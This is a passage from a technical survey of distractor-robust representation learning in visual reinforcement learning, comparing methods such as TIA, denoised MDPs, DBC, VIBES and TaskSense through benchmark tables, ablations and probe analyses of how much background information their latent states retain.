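The robot stays in x because its movements depend on the actions. Suppose the agent steps left or right at random. The forecast of x includes the action, so the robot's new position is predictable and adds no penalty. The forecast of y does not include the action, so if the robot were stored in y, each step would add a penalty of ln 2 × 0.125, or about 0.087, for a total of 4.3 over 50 steps. Reward plays a smaller part here than in TIA. It has to be predictable from x and y together, but the penalty for unpredicted changes determines most of what goes into each.

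If β is too small, however, the robot could end up in the wrong part. Suppose its body also wobbles unpredictably, which adds a penalty of 0.5 per step even when the forecast includes the action. Storing the robot in y then adds (0.5 + 0.69) × 0.125, or about 0.15 per step, to the loss, compared with 0.5 in x. The loss would improve, but the policy would no longer have information about the robot. Wang and colleagues' argument that their structure guarantees all useful information is in x holds only if the model fits the true process exactly.

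A detail of the training probably protects against this failure. KL_x adds nothing to the loss as long as it stays below 3, so storing the wobble from the example in x would not increase the loss. The same threshold also weakens the pressure to keep the background out of x. A KL of 3 is enough to identify one of 20 equally likely pictures, since e³ is about 20. If information about the robot itself uses little of that amount, the model can store a simple label for the background in x without increasing the loss, whereas storing it in y would increase the loss because y has no such threshold.

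### Results with four kinds of clutter

Wang and colleagues tested a version with two parts, x and y, on three Control Suite tasks: Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, in which an arm must reach a target. They used plain backgrounds, video backgrounds, a camera that drifts at random, and a faulty sensor. The sensor's reading shifts with the brightness of a patch of the video, which changes the reward. The returns below are averages over the three tasks, with five runs each. CURL is an agent whose encoder learns to match randomly cropped copies of the same image.

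| Condition | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | DBC | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 849 | 770 | 297 | 417 |
| Video | 598 | 228 | 407 | 188 | 478 |
| Video and faulty sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 80 | 354 |
| Video and drifting camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 68 | 390 |

The faulty sensor lowered the denoised MDP's score by only 35 points, but it lowered TIA's by 146. TIA's definition of the task explains the difference. The patch of video now helps to predict reward, so the adversary pushes it out of s⁻, even though the policy cannot affect the patch. The denoised MDP can keep the patch in y and predict its effect on reward from there.

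The drifting camera moves the robot and the background together. TIA cannot represent this motion as a separate distractor because its mask can only paste one image over another. The denoised MDP's decoder combines x and y freely, so it can apply a camera position stored in y to the whole scene. The denoised MDP's return still fell by more than half, and CURL did better, probably because its random cropping already resembles a shifting camera.

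TIA also failed on Reacher Easy with an ordinary video background. The reward in this task depends on the distance between the arm and a randomly placed ball, so the distractor state s⁻ can contain the arm's position without revealing that distance. Wang and colleagues' project page shows an example in which TIA stored the robot's position as noise and the background as signal.

These returns come from policies trained as in Dreamer, by backpropagating through imagined trajectories. When Wang and colleagues trained the policies with SAC on the same latent states, the denoised MDP scored 310 with videos and TIA scored 318. The large lead in the table therefore depends partly on how the policy learns. Wang and colleagues also chose β separately for each environment, so their method needs tuning too. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that denoised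 MDPs had higher variance and performed only moderately with distractors.

### RoboDesk

RoboDesk is a harder test of the split because it includes all four kinds of feature. A robot arm has to push a green button, which turns on a light and adds a green tint to a large television playing natural videos. The agent earns reward for moving close to the button, for pressing it, and for how green the television picture is. The video's colours therefore affect the reward, but the agent controls only the tint. The lights flicker, the camera shakes, the button's sensor drifts, and there are loose blocks on the desk.

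Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from the separate parts of each model and found that TIA's distractor model had captured nothing, while Dreamer's single state had captured everything. In the denoised MDP's images from x, only the arm, the button, its light and the green tint changed over time. The video, the camera and the lighting changed only in the images from y. Over five runs, the denoised MDP's policies generally achieved higher returns than those of the other methods.

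The decoded images are weaker evidence that x excludes the distractor than they appear. The decoder always had y during training, so it could reconstruct the television's video from y and ignore any copy in x. Any traces of the television in x might therefore not appear in the images. A probe trained on x alone would be a better test.

Wang and colleagues also retrained each encoder to estimate the arm's nine joint positions from labelled images, using training sets of 5,000 to 150,000 samples. Among the methods that read single frames, the denoised encoder had the lowest error across a wide range of training-set sizes. PI-SAC, an agent trained to keep only information that predicts the future, did better when given three stacked frames. The comparison suggests that the denoised encoder is a good starting point for locating the arm. It can't show what the encoder had left out before retraining,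 because retraining changed the encoder.

### Controlled but unrewarded

In the two-part version, neither x nor y suits the bird. Its movements depend on the agent's actions, so predicting them in y increases the loss, and leaving the bird out of the latent state makes the image harder to reconstruct. The bird therefore tends to stay in x, which the policy takes as input. The same is true of the loose blocks on the desk in RoboDesk.

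The three-part version can move such features to z, but a block qualifies only if it never affects anything else. If it can get in the arm's way, it influences x and must be part of x. In TIA, both models receive the actions, so s⁻ could in principle hold the bird. But the motion of a block that the arm pushes depends on where the arm is, so the distractor model can predict that motion only by also representing the arm.

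There is little evidence on how well the three-part version works. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions only on Cheetah Run, where the three-part version often did slightly worse and took 26 hours to train instead of 23. They suspect that its more complicated structure is harder to learn. By their own classification, none of their Control Suite environments contains a feature that is controllable but irrelevant to reward, so the comparison shows the drawbacks of adding z when it has nothing to represent. Their results therefore don't establish that a denoised MDP can remove the bird, although the method's best-known diagram shows it doing so.

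A shared cause creates a similar problem for things the agent doesn't control. Wind drives a sailing boat and bends the trees on the shore. The wind has to be in x because it affects the boat. In the two-part version, y cannot depend on x, so the trees tend to end up in x too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a finer division could remove it.

### Hidden from the policy, kept in the system

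Both methods are designed to store information about the distractors. TIA trains its distractor model to reconstruct as much of the scene as it can, and on the Control Suite that model accounts for about half of the 10 million parameters. In the denoised MDP, the task state x and the distractor state y each have 140 numbers. Because the decoder needs background information to reconstruct the scene, a probe that read the whole latent state would probably recover the background more easily than one trained on DeepMDP or DBC.

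Whether such an agent "ignores" the street therefore depends on which part of its latent state we examine. A successful split makes the part that the policy reads, s⁺ or x, invariant to the background, but the full latent state still includes the background. Fu and colleagues checked that s⁻ contains almost no information about reward, but this does not establish that s⁺ contains no information about the street.

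The two methods also differ in whether an agent still needs the distractor model after training. TIA computes s⁺ from the image, the previous s⁺ and the action, so an agent could run without the distractor model and would keep only the traces of the background that remain in s⁺. In the denoised MDP, the encoder of x takes the previous y as an input, so an agent acting from images would still need to compute y, even though the policy network never receives it. This means y can influence x at every step, and only the penalty on information in x limits that influence.

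With a reconstruction loss, some part of the model has to encode the background. TIA and denoised MDPs favor encoding it outside the policy's input, which is a weaker requirement than discarding it. A successful split is therefore little evidence of whether reward alone would make an encoder discard the background.

### Later methods that sort by controllability

Pan, Zhu and colleagues separate controllable from uncontrollable motion in Iso-Dream, another extension of Dreamer. The model learns this separation partly by inferring the action from two consecutive states, which is called inverse dynamics. Its policy acts on the controllable part but takes the uncontrollable part into account. This makes sense for driving, where the agent can't control other cars but has to avoid them.

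Jha and colleagues' system, CausalDreamer, sorts features after most of the training is over. It starts from a large world model whose image encoder learned by reconstruction, without actions or rewards. They freeze that encoder and train another layer to convert its output into four groups of 1,024 numbers, one for each combination of controllability and relevance to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. All four groups together must reproduce the encoder's original output, so the layer separates the distractors without discarding them.

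They measured the separation by rendering identical movements in front of two differently coloured backgrounds. In a task with a ball and a cup, 79% of the resulting change in the representation was in the groups labelled irrelevant to reward, and in a task with a finger that turns an object, 74% was. In the original encoder's output, the shares were 44% and 46%. The remaining 21% and 26% of the change was in the groups that predict reward, which may be enough for a probe to detect the background. The test used fixed colours instead of moving videos, and nobody tested whether the controllable groups capture what the agent controls.

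CausalDreamer's planner is also exposed to the background, because it chooses actions by predicted reward and the reward predictor takes all four groups as input. Planning still improved with the altered backgrounds. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.18 on the cup task and from 0.09 to 0.32 on the finger task. The gains may come from a better-organised representation, but they can't come from hiding the background. Jha and colleagues used 20 episodes per task and did not test the differences for significance.

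Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MInCo* that reconstruction should be dropped entirely because its loss works against the dynamics regulariser. They recorded the change each loss would make to the encoder during training on a walking task. For Dreamer, TIA, Iso-Dream and the denoised MDP, the two changes pointed in opposing directions more than half the time.

This confirms that the losses compete, but competition need not be harmful. When training settles on a compromise between two losses, their gradients on the encoder cancel, so they must point in opposite directions. Returns on the Distracting Control Suite are better evidence of harm. Sun and colleagues found that the three methods with separate parts did worse there than RePo and MInCo, which don't reconstruct the image.

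MInCo has no separate component for scenery. It trains the encoder to give matching outputs for two slightly shifted copies of an image, to predict reward, and to infer the agent's action from consecutive frames. The matching loss doesn't discourage the encoder from keeping the background, since both copies show the same one. Inferring the action encourages the encoder to keep whatever the agent moves, but removing that loss made only a slight difference. The dynamics regulariser, whose weight grows during training, is therefore most likely what pushes the encoder to discard the background. If so, MInCo, like RePo, is weak at ignoring scenery that is easy to predict.

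## How well do these agents perform, and which ingredient is responsible?

Papers on distractors use different tasks, videos and amounts of training, so their returns are rarely comparable. Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with ten other agents on the Distracting Control Suite. They used the easy tier but turned on all three kinds of distraction at once: a video background, shifting body colours and a moving camera. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps with four background videos and evaluated it with four others.

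### Eleven agents on one benchmark

Freed and colleagues ran five of the agents themselves and copied the results for the other six from earlier papers. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals. The results for RSAC, CURL and CoRe come from ten seeds each, and the rest from five.

| Agent | Result from | Mean over six tasks | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Own run | 701 ± 29 | 930 | 574 |
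| HRSSM | Own run | 599 ± 58 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | Earlier paper | 586 ± 38 | 340 | 744 |
| CURL | Earlier paper | 391 ± 22 | 253 | 678 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | Earlier paper | 343 ± 43 | 428 | 109 |
| DreamerV3 | Own run | 277 ± 10 | 332 | 547 |
| RSAC | Earlier paper | 275 ± 25 | 145 | 482 |
| SAC with RAD | Earlier paper | 270 ± 55 | 173 | 249 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | Earlier paper | 265 ± 25 | 343 | 91 |
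| SAR | Own run | 173 ± 17 | 108 | 36 |
| DBC | Own run | 68 ± 12 | 89 | 29 |

DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, still reconstructs images. CoRe trains its encoder so that each latent state matches the dynamics model's prediction for that step and can be told apart from other latent states. RAD and DrQ are methods for training on randomly distorted images, used here with SAC or QT-Opt, another algorithm that learns values.

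HRSSM, the agent from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, builds on DreamerV3 but removes its image decoder. It divides each video sequence into blocks that span space and time and masks a random share of them. One encoder processes the masked sequence, and a slowly updated copy of it processes the full one. One loss brings the masked latent state close to the full one, so the target is a latent vector instead of an image. A second loss, much like SimSR's, compares states by their rewards and predicted next states. Both branches share one memory of the past, which makes training more stable.

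VIBES scores 102 points higher than HRSSM on average (p = 0.022), but most of that difference comes from Reacher Easy, in which an arm has to touch a randomly placed target. Without that task, the averages are 655 for VIBES, 635 for CoRe and 599 for HRSSM. Reacher Easy is also the only task on which VIBES beats HRSSM by a statistically significant margin. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods favour whatever the agent's actions move and therefore underrepresent the target. On Walker Walk, CoRe and CURL did significantly better than VIBES.

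The ranking changes on Realistic ManiSkill, where the indoor scene behind the robot arm stays fixed throughout each episode. DreamerV3, with 10.5 million parameters, scored 607 for lifting a cube and 851 for turning a faucet, while VIBES, with 3.3 million, scored 562 and 757. The differences are not significant, and DreamerV3 had about twice as many environment steps, though both agents made the same number of learning updates. The methods designed to ignore distractors scored far lower, according to results Freed and colleagues copied from the HRSSM paper. HRSSM scored 284 and 278, TIA 274 and 47, the denoised MDP 155 and 71, and RePo 83 and 92.

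A fixed background therefore seems to do little harm to a model that reconstructs images, provided the model is large enough. A much smaller DreamerV3, with 0.7 million parameters, still scored 435 on the cube but only 105 on the faucet. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the conflict between reconstruction and latent prediction had little effect with simple, static backgrounds but a large effect with moving ones.

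### Why DBC did well in its own paper

In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that DBC clearly outperformed competing methods when Kinetics videos played in the background. In the comparison above, however, it came last, with only 10 points on the finger task.

One reason is that the original experiments changed only the background, whereas the Distracting Control Suite also changes the robot's colour and the camera angle, which alter the robot's own pixels. According to Luo and colleagues, the original experiments also used greyscale videos, as did some later papers whose figures show colour backgrounds. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, greyscale video was not much harder than a plain background.

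The video sets differ too. Training on only four clips does little to make an encoder generalize to new ones. The clips also run without cuts, so their scenery is predictable, and DBC's loss removes predictable scenery slowly.

The shorter training is unlikely to be the main cause, because Luo and colleagues trained DBC for about two million steps, four times as many, and it still came last. They used the published settings, which they consider well tuned for plain and greyscale backgrounds. Tuning could matter more in the comparison by Freed and colleagues, who used AI coding assistants to implement the rival methods and then checked the code. They list the settings for VIBES but not for DBC. However, they also ran HRSSM themselves and it came second, so their runs did not put every rival at a disadvantage.

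Freed and colleagues attribute DBC's failure on unfamiliar distractors to its use of Euclidean distance between next states instead of the bisimulation metric. But DBC also used Euclidean distance in the original experiments, so this alone cannot explain why the results differ.

DBC's early success also depended partly on the original Control Suite experiments not comparing it with plain SAC. In later tests by Wang and colleagues with plain backgrounds, DBC earned about a third as much reward as Dreamer, so it seems to learn poorly on these tasks even without distractors. The harder distractors reduce its performance further.

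### A re-test with 370 settings

Luo and colleagues tested whether metric losses such as DBC's make agents robust to distractors. They compared five agents that learn a metric (DBC, a version of DBC with bounded latent vectors, MICo, SimSR and Chen and Pan's RAP) with two that don't, SAC and DeepMDP. All seven learned their policies with SAC, and those that needed a dynamics model used the same kind.

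The study covers 370 combinations of task and distractor. In 20 tasks, the agent received the robot's true state instead of an image, with random numbers added as distractors. Luo and colleagues varied how many numbers they added, from 2 to 128, and how widely the numbers ranged. In 14 other tasks, the agent received images with one of six backgrounds: plain, a greyscale or colour photograph, a greyscale or colour video, or random noise in every pixel. The main comparison used the same distractors in training and evaluation, which separates learning despite distractors from handling new ones. The researchers used 12 seeds for each state-based setting and 5 for each image-based one, and averaged the returns around the two-millionth step.

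SimSR did best on most of the state-based tasks and RAP on most of the image-based ones. DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, although earlier papers had often left them out of their comparisons. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in this literature, had little effect on either. SAC's encoder learns only from value estimates, so a good score with these backgrounds is weak evidence that an additional loss helps.

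Luo and colleagues were surprised to find that random noise in every pixel was the hardest background. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, by contrast, white noise hurt Dreamer much less than video did. Unpredictable noise is not useful to encode in a latent state, so the difficulty may lie in finding the robot's outline.

The next experiments changed one part of the agents at a time, on six of the state-based tasks. The most effective change was layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each latent vector so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luo and colleagues give returns for each task, which average as follows:

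| Agent | What trains the encoder, besides value learning | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| DBC | Metric, latent prediction, reward prediction | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with bounded vectors | Metric, latent prediction, reward prediction | 520 | 570 |
| RAP | Metric, latent prediction, reward prediction | 399 | 491 |
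| DeepMDP | Latent prediction, reward prediction | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | Metric, latent prediction | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation added, DeepMDP more than doubled its average return and matched SimSR. DeepMDP gained the most, possibly because its loss functions let the encoder reduce prediction error by shrinking its latent vectors, which normalisation largely prevents. SimSR did not improve, probably because it already scales every latent vector to length 1. In the image-based tasks, nearly all the agents had layer normalisation from the start, and removing it substantially lowered returns for all of them.

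With layer normalisation, DeepMDP averaged 790, while DBC, which adds a metric loss, averaged only 312. The added loss therefore greatly reduced performance on these tasks. SimSR shows that a metric loss need not be harmful, but SimSR also depends heavily on latent prediction. Its performance fell sharply when Luo and colleagues removed latent prediction.

Returns also depend on how well the policy learns, so the researchers measured the encoder separately. Their denoising factor compares two average distances between latent states. One, P, is the distance between observations that show the same task state with different distractors. The other, N, is the distance between observations picked at random. The factor is

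(N − P) / (N + P)

If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignored the distractors completely would have P = 0 and a factor of 1.

Luo and colleagues then trained a second encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent that this encoder could not influence, so that every metric method learned under the same conditions. The metric losses removed some of the distractors, but an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state removed more. Adding reward prediction improved that encoder only slightly. Luo and colleagues conclude that a metric loss by itself adds only a marginal benefit.

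This conclusion may hold only for unpredictable distractors. The random numbers in these six tasks changed at every step, and latent prediction removes that kind of noise best. The isolated experiment therefore does not show that latent prediction would also beat a metric loss when the distractor is a video or a fixed picture.

Luo and colleagues also tried a harder version of the state-based tasks, in which they combined the state and the random numbers into one vector and multiplied it by a fixed random matrix. Every number the agent received mixed signal and noise, although an encoder could in principle undo the mixing exactly. All seven agents lost a lot of return as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR, which both use latent prediction, held up best.

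### Reward prediction and latent prediction

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) had already questioned whether the more elaborate methods were necessary in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*. They added reward prediction and latent prediction to SAC, with no metric, image decoder or augmentation, which produced an agent close to DeepMDP. On six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds, this simple agent did better than Dreamer, TIA and DBC, although the scores for TIA and DBC came from those methods' own papers. Adding image reconstruction made the simple agent worse.

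Tomar and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Without latent prediction, returns fell slightly on most tasks and more clearly on the task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Without reward prediction, the encoder mapped all images to nearly the same latent state and performance dropped badly.

The collapse occurred even though SAC's critics were still training the encoder. Tomar and colleagues explain that a critic learns from its own value estimates, which are poor early in training and become very noisy with distractors. Actual rewards give the encoder a steadier target. The researchers also tried training the latent dynamics model to match the critic's values, on the theory that a model should be accurate about whatever affects value. This worked less well than the simple agent, probably for the same reason.

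A linear reward model attached directly to the latent state did significantly worse than one with a hidden layer. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a linear model pushes the encoder to keep only information that predicts the immediate reward, whereas a hidden layer can do some of that filtering itself, which leaves more information in the latent state for choosing actions.

Luo and colleagues found latent prediction more useful and reward prediction nearly redundant, which seems to conflict with these results. But they trained the latent dynamics model differently. They computed the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and treated it as fixed, so the encoder could not reduce the error directly by moving the target. This makes collapse less likely, so reward prediction is less needed to prevent it.

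However, reward prediction must do more than prevent collapse. Tomar and colleagues also tested a contrastive version of latent prediction, which requires different states to have different latent vectors. This prevented collapse, but the agent still did much worse without reward prediction. Their distractors were videos, and a model can satisfy the contrastive loss by encoding the video, because its frames differ from one another and are easy to predict. Reward prediction probably matters more with video distractors than with the random numbers in the isolated experiment.

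Sun and colleagues point out another weakness of contrastive losses. Early in training, the cheetah may lie still for several steps. The loss then treats nearly identical images as different because they come from different time steps, which adds noise to the training signal.

The experiments by Freed and colleagues are a further test of latent prediction, since they kept the architecture and changed the training objective:

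| Version | Mean over six tasks | Ball in Cup | Finger Spin | Reacher Easy | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VIBES | 701 | 844 | 670 | 930 | 489 | 574 |
| Without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 469 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| With image reconstruction instead | 417 | 144 | 347 | 360 | 469 | 639 |

Without the adversary, VIBES trains its encoder only to predict the reward and the next latent state. The reconstruction version adds an image decoder to these two terms. It also has a term for the encoder's randomness, but that term is constant because the noise has a fixed size. Apart from any difference in how the terms are weighted, the decoder is therefore the only difference that affects training, and dropping it raised the mean from 417 to 606.

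This is surprising because earlier work found that Dreamer performs poorly without reconstruction. The encoder's noise may explain the difference. Dreamer's encoder can make its estimate vaguer until it matches the dynamics model's forecast, which loses information the policy needs. VIBES holds both the amount of noise and the length of the vector constant, so its encoder cannot do this.

Adding the adversary raised the mean by another 95 points, but about 80% of that gain came from the ball and finger tasks. The gain was statistically significant only on the ball and cheetah tasks. On Realistic ManiSkill, where the distractors hide little of the robot, the adversary made no significant difference to lifting the cube, as Freed and colleagues expected. It did help with the faucet task, which two of the six runs without it failed to learn.

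Reconstruction scored higher than the full method on Walker Walk, 639 to 574, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31), and came close to it on Cheetah Run. Freed and colleagues leave open when reconstruction remains competitive, but it did worst on tasks where the agent has to track something small, such as a ball or a target, and best on the two with large running bodies. This is consistent with how a reconstruction loss weights each part of the image in proportion to its size.

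Even with reconstruction, the VIBES architecture averaged 417, compared with 277 for DreamerV3. The fixed noise may have contributed to this difference, but the agents also differ in how they handle memory and in other details. None of these experiments varied only the amount of noise, so the bottleneck's contribution remains unknown.

The evidence most strongly supports latent prediction combined with a reward signal as the main source of robustness. This combination accounts for most of VIBES's return, and DeepMDP, which adds little else, did as well as any metric method on the six state-based tasks once its latent vectors had a stable scale. Value learning alone also does surprisingly well. SAC with layer normalisation earned 69% of DeepMDP's return on those tasks.

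### Cropping, shifting and masking

Image augmentation instead changes the images the encoder receives in training. RAD crops, flips or otherwise distorts each image at random and then trains the agent as usual. The same recorded step appears many times with different distortions, so the encoder learns to produce similar outputs for all of them. The encoder becomes invariant to the chosen distortions, whether or not they resemble the distractor.

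On the Distracting Control Suite, RAD and DrQ, which use augmentation alone, averaged between 265 and 343, less than half of VIBES's score. The learning algorithm also mattered, but which one did better depended on the task. With the same RAD distortions, QT-Opt averaged 428 on Reacher Easy and SAC 173, while on Walker Walk QT-Opt averaged 109 and SAC 249.

Tomar and colleagues tested why random cropping nevertheless does well in front of videos. In the Control Suite the robot is always near the centre of the image, so a crop removes some of the background and almost never the robot. Flipping and rotating keep the entire background, and agents trained with them did no better than the simple agent. The researchers then moved the robot off-centre or zoomed out so that more background remained after cropping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores averaged over the cheetah and walker tasks were:

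| Augmentation | Robot centred | Robot off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Tomar and colleagues describe cropping's loss as drastic, but the error margins overlap, and moving the robot off-centre made little difference. These results support their explanation only weakly, but are consistent with cropping having no advantage once the image contains much more background.

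Augmentation can also interact badly with the rest of the agent. On 25 Atari games without added distractors, Tomar and colleagues found that SPR, an agent that predicts its own latent states, lost its advantage without augmentation. But adding augmentation to a similar agent that learns a distribution over returns made it the worst agent they tested.

Random masking may be a more useful distortion than cropping, but comparing HRSSM with DreamerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of masking. HRSSM, which hides blocks of the video during training, had an average return more than twice DreamerV3's, but it also drops image reconstruction and adds a metric loss. VIBES without its adversary uses neither masking nor a metric loss, and its average return was 606, about the same as HRSSM's 599.

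In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested random masking more directly. Their agent extends DreamerV3 with a map that lets parts of the image through and dims others before encoding. The map divides a 64 by 64 image into 64 squares. A small network uses the previous latent state to set the probability of keeping each square, so the map depends on what the agent has seen so far. A penalty on the total amount kept encourages the network to hide as much as possible. To keep the network from hiding everything, the agent also has to infer its last action from the change between two encoded images. The decoder reconstructs only the filtered image.

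During training, the agent draws the map at random from these probabilities. When Islam and Huber used the probabilities directly, returns fell significantly on both tasks they tested, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run. They suggest that random maps make the encoder more robust by exposing it to many partial images, much as augmentation does. Returns also fell substantially without the action-inference loss, and fell less when the decoder had to reconstruct the whole image.

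### The cost when nothing distracts

A filter that helps in front of a video may remove something useful when the background is plain. TaskSense allows a direct comparison, because Islam and Huber tested it and DreamerV3 under both conditions with five seeds each:

| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distractors | DreamerV3, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
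| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

On plain backgrounds, TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on three or four of the tasks, but its mean score is 9% lower, and its score on Walker Run is about a third lower. Islam and Huber's statement that it matches DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds therefore holds for only some tasks. With distractors, TaskSense scored 93 points higher than DreamerV3 on average, almost entirely because of Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Neither agent learned to hop or could reliably swing up the pole with distractors present.

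TaskSense scored higher on Walker Run with distractors than without them, which suggests its results vary a lot from run to run. The published averages have no margins of error, so the size of the performance loss on plain backgrounds is uncertain.

These returns aren't comparable to those of VIBES, even though both papers name the Distracting Control Suite. Islam and Huber left the camera and the robot's colours unchanged and showed a randomly chosen video frame at every step instead of playing the clips in order. In their tests, DreamerV3 scored lower on Cartpole Swingup than in the comparison by Freed and colleagues (125 versus 339) but higher on Walker Walk (738 versus 547).

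Other filtering methods have shown losses of a similar size. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with plain backgrounds, the denoised MDP earned 6% less than Dreamer and TIA 9% less. Freed and colleagues did not test VIBES on the plain Control Suite, so its loss there, if any, is unknown.

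## How much of the background remains in the latent state?

Some researchers also examine an encoder's output directly, because returns don't measure how much of the background it keeps. They either compare distances between latent states to test whether the encoder is invariant to the background, or train a probe to test whether the background can be decoded from those states.

### Does a frame resemble others from the same room?

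Freed and colleagues tested invariance on Realistic ManiSkill, where each episode takes place in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. They compared six training runs of VIBES with six of the larger DreamerV3. For each run, they encoded 50 episodes (5,000 frames). They then found each frame's five nearest neighbours in the latent space, excluding frames from the same episode, and counted how many showed the same scene. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

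| Encoder | Same scene, Lift Cube | Same scene, Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 5.6% ± 2.4 |
| DreamerV3 (10.5 million parameters) | 40.9% ± 7.1 | 41.0% ± 7.1 |
| An encoder that ignores the scene | about 1.1% | about 1.1% |

The last row is 1 in 88. VIBES's neighbours share a scene about seven times as often as that on the cube task and five times as often on the faucet task. Its encoder depends on the background much less than DreamerV3's does, but is not invariant to it. In Freed and colleagues' published example frames, VIBES's neighbours mostly come from other rooms but show the gripper and cube in the same arrangement. DreamerV3's neighbours often come from the same room even when the gripper and cube are arranged differently.

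A share of 41% may look like moderate dependence, but it is probably close to the highest share possible. With 50 episodes and 88 scenes, many scenes occur only once, and a frame from such an episode has no same-scene neighbours to find. If the simulator draws each scene independently, the probability that at least one of the other 49 episodes uses a given frame's scene is

1 − (87/88)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.43

Even an encoder that recorded nothing but the scene would therefore average only about 43%, and DreamerV3 reaches roughly 95% of that. When a frame's scene does recur, its neighbours in VIBES's latent space share that scene about 19% of the time on the cube task and 13% on the faucet task, compared with less than 3% by chance.

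The test may exaggerate VIBES's dependence on the scene because every Lift Cube episode starts with the arm and cube in the same position. The early frames of all 50 episodes therefore show nearly the same pose, so even a faint trace of the background can determine which frames are closest. The test also uses the same 88 scenes as training, so it doesn't show how the encoder would respond to a new room.

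On Reacher Easy, Freed and colleagues plotted the latent states of the same arm movements in front of different videos. The points barely moved when only the video changed, but shifted clearly when the movement changed. They also looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 randomly chosen latent states. The neighbours had different backgrounds and robot colours, but the arm was in the same pose relative to the target.

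In some of these neighbours, the arm and target had rotated together around the centre. Such a rotation doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the encoder seems to treat the rotated arrangements as equivalent. Freed and colleagues suggest that the latent state is therefore more compact than the simulator's description of the arm, which includes absolute angles. But a probe might still recover those angles, because latent states can be close without being identical.

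### Small traces that a probe can still read

In the earlier example, one entry of the latent state held the pose x and the other held 0.01·b, a faint copy of the background. A probe could read the background even though it barely affected distances. Freed and colleagues used a distance that partly guards against this by rescaling each entry according to how much it varies. With that distance, the background in the example would count as much as the pose, and the neighbour test would detect it.

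However, training doesn't have to give the background an entry of its own. Suppose the two entries are

x + 0.01·b and x − 0.01·b

and that x and b vary equally. The background accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance of each entry, so rescaling the entries makes almost no difference. The nearest neighbours will still share a pose if the dataset contains many similar poses. Yet subtracting the second entry from the first gives 0.02·b, which a linear probe can easily learn to do.

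Noise makes this harder. Suppose b is −1 in one room and 1 in another, and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry, as VIBES does. The result of the subtraction then averages −0.02 in one room and 0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 in each. A probe that predicts the room from the sign would be right about 92% of the time. With an average over ten frames from one episode, it would almost never be wrong.

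The denoising factor of Luo and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also compares distances. If changing the distractor moves the latent state by a hundredth of the average distance between two random observations, the factor is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98 out of 1, yet a probe might still identify the distractor every time. Only a probe can detect a faint influence of the background, though distance measures are good at detecting a strong one.

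### Can a probe identify the video?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained such a probe in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*. They froze encoders that had learned control tasks in front of two background videos, then collected 100,000 steps from 800 episodes using 20 videos new to the encoders. They trained a three-layer network on 80,000 of the steps to identify the video from each latent state, and evaluated it on the rest.

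They scored the probe by its cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct video. For an ordinary classifier with 20 equally common videos, guessing gives ln 20, or about 3.00, and perfect prediction gives 0. The drop below 3.00 is a lower bound on the information about the video in the latent state. A cross-entropy of 2.00, for example, would be roughly equivalent to narrowing 20 candidate videos to seven. The team used a contrastive version of this test, in which the score for guessing can differ from 3.00, but a lower score still means the latent state contains more information about the background.

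They ran a similar test for information about the robot, with the simulator's true state in place of the video label. All the encoders also learned from value estimates:

| Encoder | Additional training signal | Information about the video | Information about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | Predict the next few rewards | High | More than TDP and RDP |
| TDP | Match each frame to one a few steps later | About the same as RSP | Less |
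| RDP | Both of the above | About the same as RSP | Less |
| DrQ | None, but images are randomly shifted | More than CRESP | Less than CRESP |
| CRESP and CRESP-T | Predict the distribution of the next few rewards | Least | Most |

RSP trains its encoder through value learning and by predicting the rewards that follow from the current image and a given series of actions. Those rewards depend on the robot's state but not on the video, so RSP is a good test of whether reward makes an encoder discard scenery. Unlike RSP, TDP can reduce its loss by encoding the video, which helps to match frames from the same episode. Yet the RSP encoder contained almost as much information about the video as the TDP encoder did. As with a predictable background in DeepMDP, no loss in RSP trains the encoder to remove information about the video that its initial random weights let through.

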